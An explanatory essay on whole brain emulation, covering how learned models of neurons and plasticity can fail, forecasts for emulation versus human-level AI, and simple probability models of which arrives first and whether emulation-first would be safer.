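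Two learned models can fit the same recordings but predict different responses to a new input. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B, B excites neuron C, and each neuron's activity is its input multiplied by the strength of the connection. Researchers activate A at a level of 1 and record a response of 6 in C. The two strengths must multiply to 6, but they could be 2 and 3, or 3 and 2. Both models predict C perfectly whenever A is the only input. If a fourth neuron adds 1 to B's activity, C's response rises by 3 in the first model and by 2 in the second.

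Recording B would determine both connection strengths. If B's activity is 2 when A's is 1, the first strength is 2 and the second must be 3. According to a seminar abstract on World Wide (2024), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity in larger networks too. Their theory also ranks neurons by how much recording each one would reveal about the rest.

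If a well-chosen sample of neurons were also enough for a large brain, researchers wouldn't need to record the others. But the student and teacher in this work were the same kind of model, so the right settings existed and training only had to find them. If a brain model leaves out neuropeptides or gap junctions, there may be no right settings to find, however many neurons researchers record.

Experiments that interfere with neurons can reveal such mistakes. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares ordinary trained networks with networks that separate excitatory from inhibitory neurons and produce spikes. Some of these biological features improved predictions of how neural activity changes when researchers switch neurons on or off with light, both in simulated data and in mice. A few facts about the brain's structure can therefore help a learned model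 predict situations outside its training data, even without a complete wiring map.

### Networks that stand in for neurons

Learned components can also replace the equations in a neuron model. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) used a detailed model of one large neuron from a rat's cortex. They gave it many random patterns of synaptic input and trained an artificial network to predict, to the nearest millisecond, when the model neuron would spike.

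A network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of a neuron accurately. When one kind of receptor, called NMDA, was removed from the detailed model, a network with one hidden layer was enough. Much of the neuron's complexity therefore came from these receptors, which make the response to several nearby inputs larger than the sum of the separate responses. A fly model with one simple equation per neuron may not need this detail, but a model of human cortex might.

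The result suggests that a learned component can compress a neuron's molecular machinery if researchers already have a good description of it. It doesn't show that learning can discover machinery nobody has described, because the training data came from a computer model instead of a living cell. The network would copy that model's mistakes. It also learned only the responses of a neuron with fixed synaptic strengths.

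Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of living mice as they watched videos. The network receives the video along with the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed, and predicts how each neuron will respond. They trained its shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice.

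To model a new mouse, Wang and colleagues kept the core unchanged and fitted only the parts that adapt it to the animal and its neurons. They scored predictions by their correlation with recorded responses, corrected for noise so that a perfect model would score 1. With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse was enough for a typical score of 0.65, while a model trained only on that mouse needed more than an hour. The shared core also improved predictions for moving dots and other artificial patterns, although they had trained it only on natural videos.

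This supports the idea that brains have enough in common for data from some animals to fill gaps in what is known about another. A laboratory might use it to supply general features of a person's visual cortex after only a short recording. However, the predictions, with a correlation of 0.65, account for only about 42 percent of the variation that a perfect model could predict.

The network also lacks interactions between neurons, which an emulation needs. Each simulated neuron's activity comes straight from the shared core, so switching off half of them would leave the other half unchanged, whereas in a mouse the remaining neurons would respond differently. The network could replace a piece of visual cortex in a hybrid if the other parts needed only its usual output. It would be much less reliable if they sent it unusual signals, or if the cortex had to change through learning.

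### Models that cannot learn

Training may set the synaptic strengths in the fly and mouse models described above, but once the models are built, the simulated animals' experiences don't change them.

The model that Shiu and colleagues used cannot learn, because activity leaves no lasting change in it. In its equations, a neuron's input fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds and its voltage with one of 20, so a tenth of a second after a spike arrives, only 1 or 2 percent of its peak effect remains. Loops of neurons could keep a signal going for longer by exciting one another, but once they fell silent, the model would return to its earlier state. A simulated fly that received a shock with a certain smell would afterwards respond to that smell the same way it did before.

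In a real fly, the experience changes some synapses. Modellers could represent this with a rule such as

change in strength = r × A × B × D,

where A is the activity of the neuron sending the signal, B the activity of the neuron receiving it, D the amount of dopamine released by the reward or punishment, and r a number that sets the size and direction of the change. The developer of the Doom fly stimulated two dopamine neurons whenever the player took damage. But this signal can't teach a model anything unless the programmer adds a rule for its effect on synapses, and the connectome doesn't contain one. In Shiu's model, dopamine neurons simply excite their targets like any other excitatory neuron.

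Finding the brain's own learning rules is difficult because several rules could explain the same experimental result. If neurons A and B always fire together, researchers can't tell whether a change in the synapse between them depends on both neurons or only on A. They need experiments in which the two neurons fire separately, at different rates and in different orders, with and without dopamine. They might have to repeat these experiments for many types of synapse and include other chemicals that affect learning.

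To train a model of how synapses change, researchers need to measure the same synapse before and after a change. Electron microscopy can image a synapse only once, and calcium imaging is usually too slow to show which of two neurons fired first. At some synapses, a difference of a few milliseconds decides whether the connection strengthens or weakens. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, but the stimulation patterns researchers use may not resemble normal brain activity.

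Recordings are also too short to show most slow changes. Worm recordings typically last 5 to 15 minutes, and in every species that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed, recordings are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's life.

A learned model can match recordings of neural activity almost perfectly and still fail later. Suppose its plasticity rule strengthens a group of synapses by an extra 0.1 percent every hour. After one hour the error would be too small to notice in a noisy recording. After 30 days the synapses would be about twice as strong as they should be, and after 90 days nearly nine times as strong. An emulated person might seem normal in conversation on the first day and then slowly lose the ability to think clearly.

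Real brains have processes that limit such drift, for example by weakening a neuron's inputs when it becomes too active. If a model included these processes, its errors might stay small. But they act over hours or days, so they are hard to measure too. A model with the wrong target for a neuron's activity would remain stable but gradually change the person's habits or memories.

Modellers could try to learn plasticity rules the way Lappalainen and colleagues learned the settings of the fly's visual system. They would use gradient descent to adjust the rule until a model fly learned as real flies do, for instance to avoid a smell after a shock. The resulting rule might not be the fly's own, since many rules could produce the same behaviour. An invented rule could be good enough for a generic emulation, which only has to think and learn at human level, but an emulation of a particular person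 would need a rule that changed its synapses as that person's brain would have changed them.

Flies may also make this approach look easier than it is. Mineault notes that a fly's wiring determines much of what its brain does and varies little between flies, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. A fly model can leave out learning and still reproduce feeding and grooming correctly, but a model of a human cortex without learning couldn't remember the beginning of a long project by the end, and most intellectual work depends on that kind of memory.

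## How the forecasts compare and what could reverse the order

Most forecasters expect human brain emulation between the late 2040s and 2125, and human-level from-scratch AI between the late 2020s and 2050. The ranges barely overlap, so AI will probably come first. How probable this is depends on how each forecaster defines the technology and how uncertain the dates are.

### Where the year 2064 comes from

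The forecast of 2064 for human brain emulation comes from a model Sandberg made after the 2008 roadmap, though writers have also attributed it to the roadmap itself. In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom mainly estimated when computers would be powerful enough. On the faster of their two trends, that would happen in 2019 for a simulation of spiking neurons and in 2033 for one that included ion channels. They concluded that emulation should be possible before mid-century if simulating ion channels captured enough detail.

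Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, had a computer generate 100,000 random scenarios. Each begins with a level of detail, usually near that of ion channels, which sets the computing power needed. The program then draws a budget for the computer, between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing. Serious work on scanning starts at some point in the next 30 years and takes about 10 years, give or take 10. The neuroscience starts at the same time but takes a much less certain time, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrives when the slowest part is ready:

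arrival date = the latest of the dates for computing, scanning and neuroscience.

In half of the successful scenarios, emulation arrived before 2064. The middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 percent fell before 2040. In a fifth of all scenarios, computers never became good enough. If those count as failures, it took until the early 2070s for half of all scenarios to succeed.

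The result depends heavily on how Sandberg extended past trends in the price of computing. An earlier version, with different price data, gave a median of 2059. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected that the price in this model soon approaches a floor. Sandberg also tried a steady exponential with no floor, but the median moved later, to 2115, because the exponential followed the slow long-run trend and missed the faster progress after 2000.

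Computing had this much influence because it was the last part to arrive in 56 percent of scenarios, compared with 35 percent for neuroscience and 8 percent for scanning. It is less of an obstacle now, since AI companies already operate clusters of about the size an emulation would need. Scenarios that waited for scanning or neuroscience tended to reach emulation earlier than those that waited for computers, so an updated model would probably give an earlier date. But that date would depend mostly on how much time the model allowed for neuroscience, which Sandberg considered the hardest part to estimate. He advised readers to take all the predictions with "a great deal of salt".

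### Newer dates for emulation

In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years of 2026, at a cost of about $100 million. If that works, he optimistically expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one in the late 2040s. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, so his range for a human emulation extends almost to 2100. He expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains.

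The forecast date for emulating a mouse brain already looks hard to meet. Schons describes a US National Institutes of Health project that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. According to the McGovern Institute, researchers expect the mouse map to take another 10 to 15 years. Most of the 2030s could therefore pass before anyone has a complete map to emulate.

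It is also unclear whether the human emulation Schons forecasts could learn. He lists plasticity among the parts that any viable emulation needs, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* interprets his date as one for a frozen emulation, whose synapses never change. If that is right, an emulation that could learn a job would come later than his date.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, some of them specialists in how the brain stores memories. Their median forecasts for emulation were 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The median respondent gave about a 40 percent chance that the structure of a preserved brain would be enough to create an emulation. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reports that Zeleznikow-Johnston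 guesses this estimate will rise as brain implants and emulations improve.

These respondents know the biology well, but few people can forecast a century ahead, so a date like 2125 may mean only that they can't see how anyone would do it. Their date for a worm is close to Schons's optimistic date for a human, so they disagree with him about the first step as well as the last, and the disagreement about the first step should be easier to settle. If nobody has emulated a fly or a young fish by 2034, Schons's later dates will lose much of their support.

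### Dates for from-scratch AI

In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed forecast dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first question requires a single system to pass several set tests, including a school exam and a video game. The second has harder tests and also requires robotic skills, such as assembling a model car.

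The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, reported later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for when is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) adds that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

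Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power give central dates in the 2030s. In the large 2023 survey of AI authors they review, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. The same respondents gave a median of 2116 for machines taking over all human labour. Some of this 69-year gap could be the time employers would need to adopt the machines, but such a long delay suggests that many respondents hadn't compared their two answers. Rewording a survey question can also move the date by 10 to 15 years.

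The AI Futures Project follows METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, seven doublings would take it from 16 hours in March 2026 to about 2,000 hours, or a working year, in the second half of 2028. Human-level AI might not arrive at the same time, because a model with a long horizon can still be unreliable.

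| Source | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | A human emulation running in real time, if one ever arrives | 2064 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | A human emulation | 2125 |
| Schons, Asimov Press | A generic human emulation, if emulating a small brain works | Late 2040s if optimistic, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Metaculus | AI that passes a set of tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus | AI that passes harder tests, including robotics | 2032 |
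| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI authors, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |

The later AI forecasts make emulation look more competitive than it is, because they hold AI to a higher standard. An emulation of an ordinary person would meet the roadmap's standard for a human emulation but fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AI, because nobody is better than most professionals at law, chemistry and accounting all at once. An AI that could match an ordinary person would presumably arrive before 2050. Metaculus's 2028 question sets too low a standard, because a system could pass its tests and still be unable to do most jobs.

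*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters. It asked which kind of machine would first be conscious, rather than which would first reach human-level intelligence. It defined a "digital mind" as any computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. The respondents thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems.

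This is fairly strong evidence of what these experts believed about which would come first, because the question favours emulation. Someone who doubts that a language model can feel anything might still expect a faithful copy of a brain to feel pain. The respondents also gave only a 50 percent chance that any digital mind would exist by 2050, and 89 percent thought a digital mind was unlikely to arrive before AGI. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

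### The probability that emulation comes first

The technology with the later median date could still arrive first. To estimate how likely that is, suppose that the logarithm of each waiting time follows a bell curve. A wait is then as likely to be more than twice its median as less than half of it. The probability that emulation comes first is

P = Φ(−ln(mE/mA) / √(σA² + σE² − 2ρσAσE)).

Here mA and mE are the median waits for AI and emulation, in years from 2027, and σA and σE measure how uncertain those waits are. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the two waits tend to be long or short together. The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

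If the median date is 2033 for AI, close to Metaculus's later date, and 2064 for emulation, the waits are 6 and 37 years, and the natural logarithm of 6/37 is −1.82. If the dates are independent, with σA at 0.8 and σE at 0.7, the square root of σA² + σE² is 1.06. Dividing the logarithm by this square root gives −1.71, which corresponds to about a 4 percent chance that emulation comes first.

The values 0.8 and 0.7 are assumptions, not figures from the forecasts. They give AI about a two-in-three chance of arriving between 2030 and 2040, and emulation the same chance of arriving between 2045 and 2101. Sandberg's results are less spread out. His middle range of 2053 to 2080 corresponds to a σE of about 0.53, which would lower the answer from 4 to 3 percent.

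The next table gives the chance that emulation comes first for other forecast dates. For emulation, 2048 is Schons's optimistic estimate and 2125 is the neuroscientists' median. The 2050 date for AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

| Median for emulation | AI in 2033, independent | AI in 2050, independent | AI in 2033, ρ = 0.5 | AI in 2050, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
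| 2048 | 12% | 53% | 5% | 55% |
| 2064 | 4% | 33% | 1% | 26% |
| 2125 | 0.4% | 9% | under 0.1% | 3% |

The two dates are probably correlated. Emulation researchers use AI to trace neurons, and both technologies need the same chips, so faster progress in AI tends to help emulation too. A world war or a long recession would delay both. If human-level AI arrived early, it could build emulations itself. Emulation usually comes first only if it is early and AI is late, and a positive correlation makes that combination rarer. The correlation of 0.5 is also an assumption, and some events would lower it. Governments could pause AI without pausing emulation, or investors could move their money from one to the other.

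The 53 and 55 percent figures come from pairing an optimistic date for emulation with a late date for a very demanding kind of AI. Schons's estimate of the late 2040s isn't a median, because nearly all of his possible errors would make emulation later. If the median for emulation is 2064, the result depends mainly on whether AI arrives closer to 2033 or 2050. The lower figures are similar to the 3 percent chance that Metaculus users gave Hanson of winning his bet with Barnett, although that bet depends on jobs disappearing.

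The calculation also assumes that both technologies eventually arrive. Sandberg's median excludes scenarios in which emulation fails, and the institute's median of 2050 excludes those in which AI doesn't arrive this century. Including them would move both medians later, and the two changes would partly cancel out.

If the 2033 forecast for AI is right, emulation would need a median arrival date of about 2039 to have even a one-in-four chance of coming first. In Sandberg's model, emulation had less than a 3 percent chance of arriving by then.

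### A long stall or a crash programme

AI would have to stall for a long time to give emulation much chance of coming first. If the median forecast for emulation stayed at 2064, the median for AI would have to move from 2033 to 2045 to give emulation a one-in-four chance, and to 2064 to give it an even chance. This assumes the stall wouldn't slow emulation research too.

Emulation could also arrive earlier if it received as much money as AI. A human emulation costing $50 billion, within Schons's "tens of billions", would take about 7 percent of what four technology companies planned to spend on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026. According to the 2026 memo, research spending on the scale of AI's would make emulation arrive significantly earlier, but is unlikely before human-level AI arrives.

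Some researchers have already considered a crash programme. David Dalrymple's talk in the Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) is titled "Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines". In the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the organiser thought Dalrymple's proposal was "huge if true" but found few people knew of it.

In the 2008 roadmap, raising the computing budget from $1 million to $1 billion brought the forecast dates forward by 11 to 19 years, but computers are no longer the main obstacle. A billion dollars is now 10 to 50 times the world's annual spending specifically on emulation. According to the 2026 memo, such a small field would take years to hire staff and build laboratories, so extra money would have almost no useful effect if AI were less than five years away.

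The order of the work also limits the gain. It would be safer to learn how synapses change before paying for a large scan, which might otherwise miss important molecules, but almost nobody is studying this at the necessary scale. The memo's author also doubts that anyone can get far with it before AI is nearly at human level.

Suppose a crash programme nevertheless halved the wait for emulation. If AI's median date is 2033 and the two dates are independent, the chance that emulation comes first would rise from 4 to 14 percent with Sandberg's date for emulation, and from 12 to 30 percent with Schons's. If AI's median is 2050, the same programme would make emulation more likely than AI to come first. People who expect AI within a few years have the strongest reason to hurry, but by their own forecast, funding such a programme would do the least to change the order.

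### An enforced pause on AI

Governments could change the order by forbidding companies to build human-level AI, but only if the pause began before anyone had built it and lasted until emulation was ready. Suppose a pause has the same chance of collapsing every year and lasts L years on average. The chance that it survives for t years is

e^(−t/L).

A pause that started in 2027 and had an expected length of ten years would have a 12 percent chance of lasting until 2048 and about a 2 percent chance of lasting until 2064. For an even chance of lasting until 2048, its expected length would have to be about 30 years. Emulation's chances of coming first would be somewhat better than these odds, because companies would need time to finish human-level AI after the pause ended.

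If governments restricted AI by limiting the number of chips in a data centre, they could also stop emulation, because one emulation needs tens of thousands of chips. To let emulation continue, they would have to exempt it and then check that nobody used the exemption to train ordinary AI. The exemption would also have to cover the software that traces neurons, which is itself AI.

The 2026 memo estimates what early funding would be worth under a different pause, in which AI can already do most of the work on emulation but governments prevent it from becoming more powerful. Emulation could then no longer come first, but it might still arrive before superintelligence.

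The memo first estimates how much time early research would save. It assumes that if human-level AI is five years away, the world will have spent $250 million on emulation by then, and that this work will shorten the later project by only one month, because AI will redo most of it better. An extra $100 million would save about 0.3 months. The saving is nearly the same if AI is three or ten years away, and falls to 0.1 months if AI is 20 years away.

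Saving 0.3 months matters only if the pause would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulations were ready. If the pause has a chance h of collapsing each month, building the emulations takes T months and the funding saves Δ months, the chance that the saving makes the difference is roughly

h × Δ × e^(−hT).

This is largest when h = 1/T, meaning the average pause lasts as long as the work. If T is 12 months and Δ is 0.3, the result is 0.9 percent. The memo lowers it to 0.3 percent because the timing probably won't be ideal.

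The memo then gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all, and a 10 percent chance that countries could agree on a pause if they were. It assumes that in such a world, having emulations before the pause collapsed would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, by 10 percentage points. Multiplying everything gives

0.3% × 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.0003%.

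So $100 million would prevent existential disaster in about three cases out of a million. A grant of $10 million would do five times as much good per dollar, on the memo's assumption that the first dollars save the most time. According to the memo, a grant of that size might be worthwhile, but $1 billion looks like a poor investment.

All these inputs are guesses, and the author calls the framework "deliberately very stylized". Early work has low value in it only if AI will be available to redo that work. If a pause began before human-level AI existed, people would have to do the work themselves, and early funding would be worth much more. If that funding brought emulation forward from 2048 to 2043, a pause with an average length of ten years would have a 20 percent chance of lasting until emulation was ready, instead of 12 percent.

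### Whether emulation should come first

People who want emulation to come first usually want this for safety. The Foresight Institute describes emulation as a way to create software intelligence that is aligned with humans simply because it is based on human brains. When people began to expect AI sooner, some asked whether emulation could be sped up enough to arrive first. The institute now has a grants programme for work on speeding it up, though it also reports the worry that the neuroscience might advance AI instead.

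An emulation would also be a familiar kind of mind. People are used to judging one another's characters, and they know roughly how much a person can remember and how quickly they can think. A government might trust a thousand copies of a respected judge more than an AI system whose goals nobody could check. Supporters also hope to improve an emulation gradually until it is superintelligent but still has human values, or to study one as a working example of those values.

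Schons took up emulation for similar reasons. He hoped that AI whose thought and behaviour came directly from human brains would be more likely to share human values. In his essay for Asimov Press, he says that the pace of AI development has made him less sure of this, and he now puts more weight on scientific and medical uses.

These hopes depend on the copy being accurate, particularly in how it learns. Medical evidence suggests that small chemical changes matter. The 2026 memo notes that common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, that benzodiazepines interfere with forming memories, and that changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. By contrast, many patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. Slightly wrong plasticity rules might therefore affect an emulated person much as years on a strong drug would.

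The errors would be especially hard to control in a hybrid. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that every gap filled by machine learning weakens the reason for trusting the copy. It is easier to train a component to be useful than to make it work the way a person's brain does. A hybrid could seem human for 30 seconds, then become steadily less human as it learned. Laboratories would be tempted to release it anyway, because it might perform its tasks well.

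An accurate copy of a human brain wouldn't necessarily be safe. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2013) addresses this question. Human values include cruelty and a love of power, and an emulated person is a file that someone else may control. Someone could steal the file and run it without the person's consent. A dictator could staff an entire police force with copies of one loyal officer, and would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse an order.

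At $40,000 an hour each, a thousand emulated officers would cost $40 million an hour, so misuse on that scale would be unlikely at first. But emulation might arrive after computing had become much cheaper. In Sandberg's model, when neuroscience was the last obstacle, emulation could arrive suddenly after a long period of seemingly little progress. In the most extreme quarter of scenarios where the last obstacle was neuroscience or scanning, a million dollars was enough to run several billion emulations. Sandberg wasn't sure how plausible those cases were, but they would give governments very little time to protect emulated people or to defend against them.

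Bostrom raised a different objection in *Superintelligence*. If from-scratch AI comes first, humanity has to survive one dangerous transition. If emulation comes first, humanity has to survive its arrival and then, later, the arrival of superintelligent AI as well. Let rE be the risk of disaster from emulation, rA the risk from AI if AI comes first, and sA the risk from AI if it comes after emulation. Emulation first is safer only if

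rE + (1 − rE) × sA < rA.

Suppose AI alone would carry a 20 percent risk and emulation a 5 percent risk. Developing emulation first would then be safer only if it reduced the risk from AI to below about 15.8 percent, which means removing more than a fifth of that risk.

Emulations might help with safety research. A laboratory could copy its best researchers and have the copies work through the night on ways to check an AI system's goals. But other laboratories could copy their best engineers and build superintelligent AI sooner, leaving less time for the checks. The first emulations would be too few and too slow to make much difference to either safety research or AI development. At the end of 2027, 1 percent of the world's AI chips could run about 50 emulations, which even at top speed would do the work of at most 250 people.
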